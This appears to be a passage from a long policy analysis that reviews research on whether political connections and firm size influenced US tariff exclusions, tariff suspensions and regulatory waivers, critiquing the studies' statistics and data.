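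Even so, two firms could have used the same product code for different goods, one with a better case than the other, since USTR usually wrote exclusions more narrowly than the code. If their goods were the same, the refused firm could have used its rival's exclusion and still avoided the tariff. To punish an opponent this way, an official would have had to word the rival's exclusion so that it left out the opponent's goods.

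The reported precision is also doubtful. Requests from the same firm or tariff list are likely to share influences, so Fotak and colleagues clustered their standard errors by firm and by list to avoid treating those requests as independent evidence. Clustering works well with dozens of groups but tends to understate uncertainty with very few, and there were only four lists.

The tables show signs of this problem. An estimate is usually called significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. In the first version of the model, the estimate for giving to Republicans is three times its standard error. Adding three controls barely changes the estimate but raises the ratio to fourteen. In one of the tests on senators, the ratio for a minor control reaches 55. The linear version appears to use a stricter standard suited to data with only a handful of groups, under which an estimate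 must be about three times its standard error to be significant even at the 10% level. By that standard, both party effects in the main version would still be significant, the effect of lobbying would be marginal, and the comparison of competing requests would offer only weak support.

The July 2024 manuscript, which contains these results, also has errors in its tables. The averages for unscaled lobbying repeat those for Republican contributions, and one column of the main table has the same control estimates as an appendix column for a different measure. Neither error affects the main version, but both make small differences between versions harder to trust.

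The sample is limited to listed companies and covers only 13% of all requests. USTR approved 14.6% of the requests in the sample and roughly 12.6% of the rest. These similar rates do not show that donations affected private companies in the same way. A private firm is less likely to have a PAC, and its owners may give in their own names instead.

### How much the stated criteria mattered

Fotak and colleagues conclude that decisions depended most on one of USTR's own criteria, whether a product belonged to "Made in China 2025". But the 67.3-point estimate behind this conclusion does not fit their own approval rates, and the linear version of their model gives a difference of 12 points, which is not statistically significant. China published no official list of the products covered, so they used one from the British newspaper *The Guardian*.

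GAO's figures also suggest that this criterion was not the most important one. Only about 8% of refusals had a stated main reason other than lack of harm or availability elsewhere. USTR approved 27% of requests in categories that the US Census Bureau classes as advanced technology, compared with 12% of other requests. A policy of refusing strategically important products should have made approvals in those categories rarer, even though they are not the same as the "Made in China 2025" categories. Reviewers also sometimes approved products covered by the Chinese plan. Fotak and colleagues cite Meco, a Tennessee maker of grills and furniture, which spent $40,000 on lobbying USTR and won several exclusions for such parts.

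The other criteria had modest effects in their model. A request was 3.3 points less likely to succeed if the applicant said substitutes were available outside China, and 1.7 points less likely if it concerned a finished product instead of a part. The researchers treated finished products as a sign that the tariff would do less harm to American jobs. USTR's reviewers assessed harm more directly, for example by comparing a product's sales with the company's revenue. Most refusals were mainly due to a lack of harm, so harm was probably the more important criterion, but the model measures it only roughly.

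### The stock-price test

If exclusions were valuable and went partly to political supporters, investors might have expected supporters to receive them. Fotak and colleagues tested this by measuring abnormal returns, which are share-price movements beyond those expected from the wider market's movements. Over the five days around a decision, approval was associated with an abnormal return of 0.51% and refusal with one of −0.10%. For the median firm, worth about $10 billion, a 0.51% gain is about $51 million.

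Fotak and colleagues then divided the donor firms by how much more they had given to Republicans than to Democrats. When USTR approved a request, shares rose by an average of 2.18% for firms that leaned less towards Republicans and fell by 0.81% for those that leaned more towards them. They argue that investors already expected the better-connected firms to win, so approvals surprised them only when other firms received them. If so, refusals should have hurt the shares of better-connected firms more, but that result appeared only in the shortest, two-day window.

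The test treats each decision as a separate event, but USTR decided requests in batches. It announced its exclusions for all four lists in 37 notices, and the average firm in the sample had filed about 19 requests. The 890 approvals in the main test therefore probably fall on a small number of days, often with several for the same company. The comparison by party uses only 85 approvals in one group and 169 in the other. If a company received several approvals in the same week, unrelated news about it could be counted once for each approval.

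The dollar values are also too large to be plausible. Fotak and colleagues say that the 1,022 approvals added about $57 billion to the value of the applicants, but at $51 million each the total would be $52 billion. The discrepancy may come from an earlier estimate, because the paper's introduction gives an average return of 0.55%, which would imply about $56 billion. More seriously, GAO estimated that exclusions had saved all importers only about $14 billion in tariffs by the end of 2020. That figure covers some 6,700 approvals but omits some refunds. A sixth of those approvals could hardly have been worth four times the total saving. The stock-price test may show that investors welcomed exclusions, but it does not reliably measure what an exclusion was worth.

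### Lobbying on the tariffs themselves

Unlike Fotak and colleagues, Yan counted only lobbying that mentioned the Section 301 tariffs and took place during the same round of requests. The data cover nearly all 53,000 requests, including those from private companies. Yan grouped each parent company with its subsidiaries because the parent often lobbies while a subsidiary files the request.

| Tariff list | Requests | Share with lobbying | Approved, with lobbying | Approved, without lobbying (calculated from Yan's figures) |
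|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,813 | 12.6% | 33.1% | 32.8% |
| Second | 2,869 | 13.4% | 62.8% | 33.5% |
| Third | 30,283 | 7.5% | 14.1% | 4.2% |
| Fourth | 8,780 | 9.5% | 10.3% | 6.2% |
| All | 52,745 | 9.2% | 22.4% | 11.9% |

Yan states that about 9% of requests from firms that did not lobby succeeded, but the paper's table implies about 12%. Yan describes the 9.2% in the third column as a share of firms, but it matches the share of requests filed by groups that lobbied (4,839 of 52,745). Treating it as a share of requests gives a success rate of 11.9% for requests without lobbying. Yan's 9% may be an average across sectors, which would give a sector with few requests as much weight as one with thousands. With the corrected rate, the gap in success rates between requests with and without lobbying is about 10 percentage points instead of 13.

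On the first list, which produced about half of USTR's approvals, requests from firms that lobbied did no better than the rest. On the third list, they succeeded more than three times as often as the rest. Lobbying may have helped more there because reviewers had 30,000 requests and only minutes for each. But the gap in percentage points was widest on the second list, which was handled by the same few lawyers as the first. Only about 380 requests on that list came from firms that lobbied, so one or two companies with many requests could have produced much of the difference.

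Part of the overall gap exists because firms lobbied more on the first two lists, where all applicants had a better chance of approval. Comparing requests only within the same list reduces the gap to about 8 percentage points. Yan's regression also compares requests within the same industry and year, and controls for how much of the product came from China, how easily buyers could switch suppliers and how many requests shared the same code. With these controls, lobbying raised the chance of approval by 5.0 percentage points in a linear model and about 3.4 in a logit model.

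Yan's linear model estimates an effect of 5 points with a standard error of 2.4, so the data are consistent with an effect from close to zero to nearly 10 points. Eldes and colleagues put the effect at 10 to 16 points after correcting for selection into applying, a correction Yan does not make. Yan's model also leaves out firm size, campaign contributions and the quality of the application, any of which could account for part of the 5 points.

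Some other results suggest that officials responded to economic harm. Requests were more likely to succeed when a larger share of imports came from China, and less likely when buyers could easily switch to other suppliers. Yan also found that products with more domestic production were more likely to receive exclusions, and interprets this as a sign that officials were responding to exposed industries. That finding is harder to reconcile with the availability criterion, since a product that American factories make in large quantities should have been easier to buy outside China.

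Of the 203 corporate groups that lobbied, 89 won no exemptions. These unsuccessful groups had filed a median of four requests, though one had filed 201. A firm that filed four requests, each with a 22% chance of approval, would lose all of them more than a third of the time.

### Firm size

Among listed companies, size had no consistent effect. Approved requests came from slightly larger firms on average, but in Fotak and colleagues' main model the estimated effect of size is almost exactly zero, and it becomes negative when they add executives' donations. The number of employees made no clear difference either. This fits what USTR told GAO about harm, since a company with billions in revenue could more easily absorb a tariff on one product.

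Large firms could still receive more relief because they filed more requests. The listed firms in the sample filed about 19 each, while the average across all applicants was fewer than 12, even including the company that filed more than 10,000.

Eldes and colleagues asked whether a firm's size changes what lobbying can achieve and concluded, as their title states, that it works for big firms. This does not contradict the result for listed companies. Size could affect whether lobbying works even if it makes no difference for firms that do not lobby. Also, almost every company in the sample of listed firms would count as large in a database that includes private ones, so comparing them could easily miss a difference between a small importer and a multinational.

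An advantage limited to big firms is somewhat harder to explain by information alone, because a small importer that depends on one product has a stronger claim to severe harm and should benefit at least as much from good evidence. But large companies may be better at producing that evidence, since they have customs lawyers, sourcing records and sales data that a small firm lacks. They may also matter more to politicians, and approval rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

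### Favours or information

In all three studies, lobbying was associated with a higher chance of approval, though the association was less reliable in the one by Fotak and colleagues. Yan's view that lobbying informed officials is consistent with GAO's description of the reviews, since a reviewer with 10 or 15 minutes would find a clear, well-documented case much easier to approve.

The same description suggests that the first reviewers were unlikely to have favoured donors. They were mostly contractors working through thousands of files, and they would have had to look up PAC records to know whom a company had supported. If officials did favour Republican donors, it was more likely because someone senior intervened, or because a legislator or lobbyist drew attention to a particular request. The general counsel could change a recommendation without recording why, so the files might not show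 it.

The penalty for supporting Democrats remains the best evidence of favours. Fotak and colleagues found no such effect of donations on exclusions from the steel and aluminium tariffs, which a different department decided. But their model does not include lobbying on the China tariffs specifically, and Yan's does not include donations. If firms that favoured Republicans were also more likely to hire lobbyists once the tariffs began, that lobbying could explain some of the apparent reward for donations.

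## Steel, aluminium and other tariff relief under different procedures

Fotak and colleagues used the steel and aluminium exclusions as a comparison for the China exclusions. They expected less favouritism because Commerce faced closer oversight, including from an inspector general, who audits a department independently of its leaders. But Commerce also used different criteria, gave domestic producers a formal way to object and approved most requests. Any of these differences could have changed how much political connections mattered.

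### How Commerce decided

In March 2018, President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on many steel imports and 10% on many aluminium imports. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets presidents restrict imports that threaten national security. Firms that used these metals in the United States could ask for exclusions, with a separate request for each product. GAO describes four steps:

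1. Customs officials checked that the product matched its customs code, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security checked that the form was complete.
2. The Bureau posted the request online, and US producers could object. From September 2018, the applicant could answer an objection and the objector could reply.
3. If anyone had objected, the International Trade Administration, another part of Commerce, assessed whether a US producer could supply the product and made a recommendation.
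4. The Bureau considered national security, and a deputy assistant secretary decided.

Commerce could approve a request if US producers could not make the product within eight weeks, in sufficient quantity or to a satisfactory quality. It could also approve one on national security grounds, but had not done so by November 2019. If no producer objected, officials treated the product as unavailable in the United States.

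Commerce mainly asked whether a US factory could supply the product, which is easier to answer from evidence than whether a request met USTR's undefined test of severe harm. GAO's figures imply that Commerce approved, at least in part, 74% of the 76,410 requests it had accepted through the government's public comment website and decided by November 2019, compared with 13% at USTR.

Commerce officials still had discretion. They told GAO that they did not check whether applicants needed the quantity they requested or whether objectors could supply it, although false statements were a crime. GAO also found 222 requests that Commerce had refused even though every objector said it would need more than eight weeks to supply the product. Officials said they could accept a longer wait if it still met the applicant's needs, for example when the import would take just as long to arrive.

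### How objections gave large producers influence

US producers had 30 days to object to a request, according to *Investigating Product Exclusion Requests for Section 232 Tariffs* from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. An objection greatly reduced the chance of approval.

| Count | Approved without an objection | Approved with an objection |
|---|---|---|
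| Steel, July 2019 (Mercatus Center) | 59% | 13% |
| Aluminium, July 2019 (Mercatus Center) | 57% | 9% |
| Steel, November 2019 (GAO) | 86% | 18% |
| Aluminium, November 2019 (GAO) | 93% | 53% |

Both counts were made early. The Mercatus Center's rates are lower, apparently because they include requests that Commerce had not yet decided, while GAO's cover only decided requests. This matters most for aluminium, where more than 60% of the requests with objections still had no decision in November 2019.

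GAO's figures also suggest that objections caused much of the delay. Producers had objected to about a quarter of all requests, but to 83% of those still waiting for a decision.

A lower approval rate after an objection does not by itself show undue influence. Producers are most likely to object when they make the product, and Commerce was supposed to refuse exclusions for products that US firms could supply. But the process let a producer use the same spare capacity to oppose many requests. If ten applicants each wanted 40,000 tonnes, a producer with 50,000 tonnes of spare capacity could truthfully tell each one that it could fill the order. It could supply only one of them, but Commerce might refuse all ten requests.

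Steel producers may have objected to requests for much more steel than they could supply. According to the Mercatus Center, they had objected to requests for 153.5 million tonnes by July 2019, but they made only 86.6 million tonnes in 2018. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since several producers could object to the same request. But the Mercatus Center also reports that each producer's objections in the first 12 months covered more steel than it made in a year, which double counting across producers cannot explain.

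A few large companies filed many of the objections. Although 75 producers objected in steel, US Steel and Nucor filed 34% of the objections, covering 59% of the quantity opposed. In aluminium, three producers filed 53% of the objections, covering 79% of the quantity. GAO later found that five companies had filed 87% of aluminium objections and another five had filed 49% of steel objections.

Large producers make more products, so they have more reasons to object. The fixed costs of objecting, like those of applying for relief, also matter less to a large firm. The procedure could therefore favour large firms even if officials ignored the applicant's size.

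### Two studies of political spending

Fotak and colleagues used 14,671 requests from listed firms to test whether applicants' political spending affected Commerce's decisions. Commerce approved 88.8% of them. Approval had no detectable relationship with lobbying, donations to either party or the firm's size. A request was much less likely to succeed if producers objected, and more likely if the applicant said that no US firm made the product.

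Another group of researchers studied a much larger set of steel requests, filed after Commerce opened its own website for exclusions. They found that firms that spent more on lobbying were less likely to succeed, and that requests for larger quantities also did worse.

| | Fotak and colleagues | Study of later steel requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 14,671 | 163,522 |
| Applicants | Listed firms | 957 firms, mostly private |
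| Metals | Steel and aluminium | Steel |
| When firms applied | Apparently March 2018 to June 2019 | June 2019 to January 2021 |
| Approval rate | 89% | 61% |
| Lobbying measure | Spending around the 2016 election, divided by assets | Total spending in the year of the request |
| Link between lobbying and approval | None detected | Negative |

Neither study found that lobbying helped, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Fotak and colleagues also estimated a negative effect, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. At least 90% of the requests in their sample came from firms that had spent nothing on lobbying, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect in either direction.

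Their test of donations was also weak. The standard deviation of donations to Republicans was only about $0.30 per million dollars of assets, compared with about $6 in their China sample. Their estimate for these donations is 0.064, plus or minus about 0.65, compared with 0.055 for the China exclusions. For donations to Democrats, the estimate is −0.26, plus or minus about 0.41, compared with −0.16 for China. Estimates from different probit models are not strictly comparable. Any effect was also too uncertain to detect among firms that gave so little, so these results do not show that a dollar of donations mattered less at Commerce than at USTR.

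The study of later requests has more data on private companies, but its lobbying result is hard to interpret. The lobbying measure includes a firm's spending on all subjects that year. Firms may also have lobbied because they expected their requests to fail. In that case, lobbying would be associated with a lower approval rate even if it helped.

The researchers suggest that officials may have refused lobbying firms to avoid appearing to favour them, or may have assumed these firms could afford the tariff. They also suggest that officials may have preferred to protect US steelmakers. They could not observe how officials reached their decisions, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

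Differences between products could also explain the result. The model controls for the applicant's industry and for whether anyone objected, but not for the specific product or the strength of the objection. If firms that lobbied heavily tended to import types of steel that US mills could easily make, they would have been refused more often regardless of their lobbying. The paper also tests the number of government agencies a firm lobbied. It says that lobbying more agencies "also" made refusal less likely, but its main finding is that lobbying made refusal more likely, so the wording may be a slip.

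The finding about larger requests is surprising, because a US producer should find it harder to supply a larger quantity. The researchers suggest that officials may have worried more about the effect of large exclusions on domestic mills. But the size of a request doesn't necessarily reflect the size of the firm, because a large company could file many requests for small quantities. The 957 applicants filed an average of 171 requests each.

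The same study found that requests did better when the steel came from a country that often voted with the United States at the United Nations, or one that had supplied a larger share of US steel imports before the tariffs. Neither factor was among Commerce's supply criteria. Diplomatic considerations may therefore have affected some decisions, although the steel products from different countries may also have differed.

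Listed firms seem to have done better than other applicants. Commerce approved 89% of the requests in Fotak and colleagues' sample of listed firms. If the sample comes from the same decisions that GAO counted, as their description suggests, Commerce approved about 71% of the rest. Requests in the sample also drew about half as many objections each. Listed firms may have made fewer paperwork errors or imported more products that US mills did not make. A model that compares only listed firms and holds objections fixed cannot measure either advantage.

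### Whether oversight made the difference

Fotak and colleagues found no detectable political effect at Commerce, which they attribute to its greater transparency and oversight. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of oversight from that of other differences between the programmes. Commerce approved complete applications almost automatically if nobody objected, so a political connection could have made little difference to them. USTR's vaguer criterion gave its officials more room to favour some applicants. USTR also published its requests and decisions, so publication alone cannot explain the difference.

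The inspector general's findings also make oversight a less convincing explanation. In October 2019, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, in its *Management Alert* (2019), warned that a lack of transparency was contributing to the appearance of improper influence. Steel Market Update (2019), a trade publication, reported three findings from the alert:

- there was evidence of an unofficial appeals process;
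- communications with an objector had led officials to change their internal review criteria;
- officials had held discussions with interested parties without documenting them.

An appearance of improper influence does not prove that influence decided any case. But a change in the review criteria could have affected many requests at once, and other applicants cannot respond to what officials heard in undocumented discussions. By the time the inspector general issued the alert, Commerce had decided most of the requests from the period that Fotak and colleagues studied. The prospect of an audit could still have deterred favouritism, but it did not prevent these discussions.

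In January 2021, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published its full audit of the exclusion process, *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent*. The audit found that Commerce had denied requests based on incomplete and contradictory information, and recommended that the department re-examine its review process to ensure that officials used complete and accurate information.

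Both studies of political spending measured the connections of firms that requested exclusions, but the change in review criteria followed contact with a firm that opposed exclusions. If steel and aluminium producers used political connections to block requests, neither study would have measured it. A well-connected objector could have harmed connected and unconnected applicants alike, leaving no relationship between an applicant's own spending and its success.

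GAO's 2020 audit found other problems that could favour some firms even without political influence being involved. Nearly half of the steel requests that Commerce refused failed only because of technical errors, such as a wrong customs code. For several months in 2018 and early 2019, customs officials checked the codes at the end of the process, so an applicant could go through the whole review before learning of a mistake. After Commerce moved the check back to the start, it rejected such requests without a decision, and it rejected one applicant four times over 16 months.

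Commerce also missed its own deadlines for about three-quarters of requests, and 841 took more than a year. Importers had to pay the tariff in the meantime. They could claim a refund if Commerce approved their request, but under the rules before August 2019 the refund went back only to the date Commerce posted the request, not the date they filed it. A company with plenty of cash could bear that delay more easily than a small manufacturer.

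The process later improved. GAO's 2021 follow-up audit found that Commerce was deciding more than 80% of requests on time and rejecting 10% for errors, down from 18%. Requests with objections still took an average of 143 days, compared with about 45 days for those without. In 2020, Commerce also created general exclusions for some products. Importers of those products no longer had to apply, so having a specialist to prepare each request was no longer an advantage.

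### Tariff suspensions passed by Congress

Research on tariff relief from Congress shows more about objectors because it measures lobbying both for and against relief. Congress can suspend the ordinary tariff on a product for two or three years. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) studied more than 1,400 bills proposing such suspensions, introduced between 1999 and 2006. The suspensions were worth an estimated total of $1.6 billion in tariff revenue.

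An importing firm asks a member of Congress to introduce a bill suspending the tariff on a product. The product description can be very narrow; one bill, introduced for Michelin, covered presses for making off-road radial tyres with rims at least 63.5 centimetres wide. The US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that studies trade, then asks domestic producers whether they make a similar product and whether they object. Congressional committees choose which suspensions to include in a larger bill, which Congress passes by unanimous consent.

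| Position of domestic producers | Bills that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No opposition | 90% |
| Opposition from a firm that did not lobby | 26% |
| Opposition from a firm that lobbied | 10% |

Lobbying by the applicant made a much smaller difference in the raw figures. Bills succeeded 80% of the time when the applicant had lobbied and 75% when it had not. Ludema and colleagues counted a share of each firm's total lobbying spending, based on how many of the subjects it reported were related to the bill. This measure is more specific than total lobbying spending, but it does not show how much a firm spent on a particular suspension.

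In the regression analysis, each opponent that did not lobby reduced a tariff suspension bill's chance of success by about 19 percentage points, and a single opponent that lobbied reduced it by about 42 points. One firm could defeat a suspension because a legislator who took up its objection could withhold unanimous consent. Still, about 20% of the opposed bills passed.

It is difficult to explain as a quid pro quo why opponents that spent nothing had an effect. In Grossman and Helpman's model, producers without a lobby would not receive protection, yet these firms often kept the tariff in place by answering a survey. Ludema and colleagues conclude that objections gave legislators useful information about who would lose from a suspension. That information may have been political as well as economic, because legislators care about firms and voters in their own districts. The result also held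 when the measure of political spending included campaign contributions.

Firms choose which bills to oppose, perhaps objecting mainly to bills that were already likely to fail, or only to those that seem likely to pass. To account for this, Ludema and colleagues used several factors that influence a firm's willingness to object but should not otherwise affect a bill's chances. For example, a firm seeking its own suspension may avoid objecting to another firm's bill for fear of retaliation. They still found that opposition reduced the chance of success, and lobbying by applicants had a clearer positive effect than in the simpler analysis.

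This method works only if the chosen influences have no other connection to the outcome. A firm with its own bill may also have allies in Congress, and its presence could then affect a competitor's bill directly. The researchers argue that legislators lacked ready access to the relevant information, but this is hard to test.

Unopposed bills also succeed often partly because legislators and firms have little reason to introduce a bill they expect to fail, so the 79% success rate for all bills does not show that Congress would approve most possible suspensions. Pinsky and Tower, whose earlier work Ludema and colleagues discuss, argued that the system favoured large firms and encouraged companies to spend effort seeking special treatment. They recommended a system like New Zealand's, which granted suspensions automatically if nobody objected.

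An automatic rule would reduce the value of an applicant's connections in uncontested cases, but producers could still block a suspension by objecting. Under Commerce's procedure, which came close to such a rule, much depended on checking whether the objector could really supply the product.

### From exclusions to requests for wider tariffs

Commerce stopped granting Section 232 exclusions in February 2025. The government then introduced a process that let US producers ask it to extend the steel and aluminium tariffs to more products, including those their competitors imported. Producers could previously only object to importers' exclusion requests, but now they could start a case themselves. Exclusions had relieved the applicant of tariffs, while a successful request under the new process would impose them on the applicant's rivals.

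A study of favouritism in this newer process would therefore need to measure the connections of both the firms that request tariffs and the importers that would pay them. It would also need to count the products for which no producer requested a tariff. An importer may avoid a tariff because officials rejected a request for it, or because no US competitor had the money or incentive to make one.

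## Waivers from health, fuel, pollution and securities rules

Officials can also excuse firms from rules meant to protect patients, investors or the environment, but researchers have studied political connections in these programmes much less closely than in tariff exclusions. Most of the evidence comes from audits and counts of who received waivers. It covers campaign contributions poorly, but it helps explain how larger firms can gain an advantage before officials judge their requests, or by bargaining over other matters.

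### Health insurance waivers and the claim about unions

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 banned health plans from capping what they pay each year for essential care, starting in 2014. Until then, the Department of Health and Human Services allowed caps above a minimum that rose from $750,000 in the first year to $2 million in the last. Many employers offered cheap "mini-med" plans with much lower caps. The Center for Consumer Information and Insurance Oversight, now part of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), could grant these plans temporary waivers. According to CMS's *Annual Limits Policy*, employers and insurers had estimated that the new minimum could raise mini-med premiums so much that employers would drop coverage.

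A plan qualified if the minimum would significantly raise its premiums or significantly reduce access to benefits. GAO's *Private Health Insurance* (2011), an audit that Congress ordered, describes how CCIIO applied this test. Staff made recommendations, and the director or another senior manager made the final decision. Officials tended to approve plans with a projected premium increase of 10% or more and refuse those with an increase of 6% or less. They looked more closely at plans in between. They told GAO they could not rely on percentages alone, because a small percentage of a high premium can be a large sum.

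By 25 April 2011, CCIIO had received 1,415 applications. It had approved 1,347 (95%) in full and 25 in part, and had refused 40. Three were still pending.

Critics claimed that the Obama administration was favouring unions. The table below combines GAO's two categories of union plans. The 25 applications that CCIIO approved only in part count as both approved and refused.

| Applicant | Approved | Refused | Approval rate | People in approved plans |
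|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers that insure their own staff | 528 | 14 | 97% | 445,527 |
| Health reimbursement arrangements | 457 | 0 | 100% | 116,379 |
| Union-linked plans | 342 | 43 | 89% | 1,552,371 |
| Insurance companies | 39 | 7 | 85% | 873,326 |
| Others | 6 | 1 | 86% | 108,090 |

Union-linked plans received only a quarter of the approvals, but they covered half of the people in approved plans, which makes the criticism understandable. Their share of people was higher because the plans were large, with about 4,500 members per approved application, compared with about 840 for employers that insured their own staff. CCIIO refused union-linked plans more often than it refused those employers.

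The Congressional Research Service's *Waiving the Restriction of Annual Limits in Private Health Insurance* (2011) reports no obvious bias in the public application materials. It also cites the Government Accountability Office's finding that the Center for Consumer Information and Insurance Oversight based its decisions on premiums and access, not on whether the applicant was a union.

These reviews make it unlikely that CCIIO approved union plans simply because they were union plans. They do not rule out favouritism, because officials could have favoured unions and still refused them more often if their applications were weaker. A better test would compare union and other plans that projected similar premium increases. GAO read all 65 files with a refusal and a random sample of 58 approved ones, but did not publish that comparison.

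The files broadly match the stated test. Of the 58 approved applications, 39 projected a premium increase of at least 10%, while 48 of the 65 refused applications projected 6% or less. Another 16 approved applications projected no increase and relied on the claim that people would lose access to benefits. Officials had no percentage to guide them in those cases, so they had more room to favour an applicant.

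Refused applicants could also ask CCIIO to reconsider. Of the 27 that did so with additional information, CCIIO had approved 24 and not yet decided on the other three. An applicant that understood the process well enough to try again therefore had an excellent chance of approval, whatever its political connections.

### When officials approve almost everyone

When a programme grants nearly every request, favouritism can have little effect at the approval stage. If officials approved 95% of requests and ignored political connections, 40 connected applicants would still all succeed about 13% of the time by chance, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence that connections helped. Connections could have made far more difference to the China tariff exclusions, because USTR refused most requests.

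CCIIO approved 89% of union-linked applications and 98% of all others, so it refused union-linked applications about five times as often. It refused no health reimbursement arrangements (accounts from which employers repay medical expenses), and excluding these lowers the ratio to about three. CCIIO refused so few applications that a handful of different decisions could change these ratios considerably.

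Even when approval is almost automatic, waivers can favour firms that know to apply. GAO estimated that the approved plans covered 17% of the people in private plans with annual limits. Some of the other 83% were in plans with caps high enough to comply without a waiver, but nobody knows how many were in plans that could have qualified but never applied.

Larger plans may have applied sooner. The Heritage Foundation's *HHS Waivers of Regulations on Health Plan Annual Benefit Limits* counted waivers for 1,040 plans with 2.62 million members by the end of February 2011, an average of about 2,500 members per plan. If that count is comparable with GAO's, the waivers CCIIO granted over the next two months covered an average of about 1,400 members each. That drop would fit the theory that fixed application costs deter smaller applicants, although the smaller plans may have needed waivers later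 in the year.

Timing mattered because applications soon closed. In June 2011, CCIIO (2011) announced that it would stop taking them on 22 September. Plans that had won a waiver before 17 June could extend it until 2014 if they filed by the same date (CMS 2011). An employer that first heard of the programme in October was too late, even if its case was as strong as those CCIIO had approved. A company with a benefits lawyer was probably less likely to miss the deadline.

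HHS regularly published a list of approved waivers, with each company's name and the number of people covered. GAO got the figures on refusals directly from CCIIO. Matching the public list to campaign contributions could have shown how many recipients were donors, but not whether donors were approved more often than other applicants.

### Small refineries with large owners

The Renewable Fuel Standard, part of the Clean Air Act, requires refiners to blend biofuel into petrol and diesel or buy credits from others who have done so. A small refinery can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year for an exemption on grounds of disproportionate economic hardship, as JD Supra, a legal publisher, explains. Before deciding, EPA must consult the Department of Energy and consider both that department's study of small refineries and "other economic factors", a phrase that gives EPA considerable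 discretion.

The Clean Air Act defines a small refinery as one that processes an average of no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day. The limit applies to each refinery, not to the company that owns it. A company with ten refineries that each process 70,000 barrels a day can seek exemptions for all ten, while a company whose only refinery processes 80,000 barrels cannot apply. The larger company can also use the same lawyers and consultants for all ten petitions.

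It makes sense to judge refineries separately because a small plant may have higher costs per barrel even if its owner is rich, and the owner might close it if those costs made it unprofitable. But an exemption meant to help small businesses should also take the owner's finances into account. Officials could do this when they assess hardship, or Congress could apply the size limit to the whole corporate group.

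GAO's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022) found that the number of EPA exemptions for small refineries had risen and fallen sharply from year to year, and that neither EPA nor the Department of Energy had adequate procedures to ensure that decisions were valid. An extract from the audit in Biofuels Digest's *GAO report finds EPA and DOE policies on small refinery exemptions* describes the decisions as appearing "ad hoc". EPA also routinely missed its 90-day legal deadline, taking more than 200 days to decide over half of the petitions in five of the nine years GAO analysed.

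As with the steel and aluminium tariffs, large companies can probably bear such delays more easily. While a refinery waits, it has to decide whether to buy credits it may not need.

Much of the dispute was over whether small refineries recover what they spend on credits by charging more for fuel, as EPA had concluded. If they all do, the cost of credits causes none of them disproportionate hardship, so there is no reason to exempt any. Agri-Pulse's *RFS small refinery exemption denials questioned in GAO report* recounts that GAO recommended that EPA reassess its conclusion, but EPA disagreed. It also quotes a biofuel industry representative who thought GAO should have investigated "gross mismanagement" of the exemptions under earlier heads of EPA.

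In June 2022, EPA announced that it was denying 69 petitions, an action GAO (2023) later considered in a legal decision. Applying one economic conclusion to every petition makes it harder to favour a particular refinery, but it also lets a new administration change the result for all of them by changing its view of fuel prices. Refiners then have a reason to support the party with the more favourable view. Comparing refineries in the same year would not detect this political influence, because they would all get the same answer.

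More recent decisions favoured more of the applicants. EPA's *August 3, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) covers six petitions from four refineries for the 2023 and 2024 compliance years. EPA granted one full exemption and two exemptions from half of the obligation, found the other three petitions ineligible, and denied none. It therefore approved 50% of all the petitions, or 100% of the eligible ones. Six petitions are too few to show whether the owner's size or politics affected the decisions.

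This audit, like GAO's tariff audits, examined procedure and did not test for favouritism. Poor procedures make favouritism easier to hide, but they also produce inconsistent decisions where there is none.

### Securities waivers for large financial firms

The strongest evidence of an advantage for large firms comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A firm that breaks certain securities laws automatically loses some privileges. For example, it may no longer be able to sell securities privately without registering them. A large, widely followed company may also lose its status as a "well-known seasoned issuer", which lets it sell securities to the public as soon as it files the paperwork. The loss of this status can last three years, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Stated Waiver Policy Resets Commission to Simultaneously Consider Enforcement Settlements* (2025).

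The SEC can waive these disqualifications if the firm shows "good cause". According to SEC Actions' *The Disqualification Provisions and the SEC’s Use of Wavers*, a lawyer's commentary, staff consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, which employees were responsible and what the firm has done to prevent another. They also consider how disqualification would harm the firm and third parties.

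Urska Velikonja, a law professor at Georgetown University, published a study of these waivers in 2015 and later summarised it for Congress in *Written Testimony of Urska Velikonja* (2019). She explained that the SEC's five commissioners had delegated most decisions to staff, although any commissioner could ask for a vote. Between July 2003 and December 2014, almost 82% of waivers went to large financial firms, which she defined as brokers or investment advisers that had more than 1,000 employees and belonged to publicly traded companies. These firms made up less than 4% of the defendants in SEC enforcement cases.

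These shares imply that large financial firms received more than a hundred times as many waivers per defendant as everyone else, but that ratio greatly exaggerates any favouritism. Many other defendants had no use for a waiver, because they were individuals or small businesses that did not plan to sell securities in the ways the waivers allow. Only large companies can be well-known seasoned issuers, so nearly all waivers that preserve this status must go to them.

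Thaya Brook Knight, who worked at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, raised a similar objection in *Why We Need the SEC's 'Bad Actor' Waivers* (2015). Knight pointed out that Velikonja had counted 201 granted waivers but could not tell how many firms had asked for one. If large firms made 82% of the requests, their share of the waivers would be unsurprising.

Velikonja also found that financial firms belonging to public companies almost always received a waiver when they were disqualified, which partly answers this objection. This rate is a share of disqualified firms, not of all defendants, so it does not depend on knowing how many firms applied. To show favouritism, a study would still need the same rate for smaller disqualified firms with similar violations. Velikonja says that staff continued to deny waivers to individuals and small firms, but the SEC did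 not publish its refusals, so nobody outside the agency could calculate that rate.

The SEC's chair at the time, Mary Jo White, denied that approval was automatic. In a speech in March 2015, she gave figures for 2014, which Orrick's *Striking the Balance* reports:

| Type of waiver | Granted | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of securities without registration | 13 | At least 14 |
| Status as a well-known seasoned issuer | 7 | At least 4 |

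An approval rate of about half does not contradict Velikonja's results. Her data cover more than eleven years, while White's figures cover only one, during which the commissioners were publicly arguing about whether they had been too lenient. White rejected the idea that any institution was "too big to bar", as Akin Gump's *WKSI Waivers* (2015) recounts, but she gave no figures by firm size. If most of the refused firms were small, large firms could still have received nearly every waiver they wanted.

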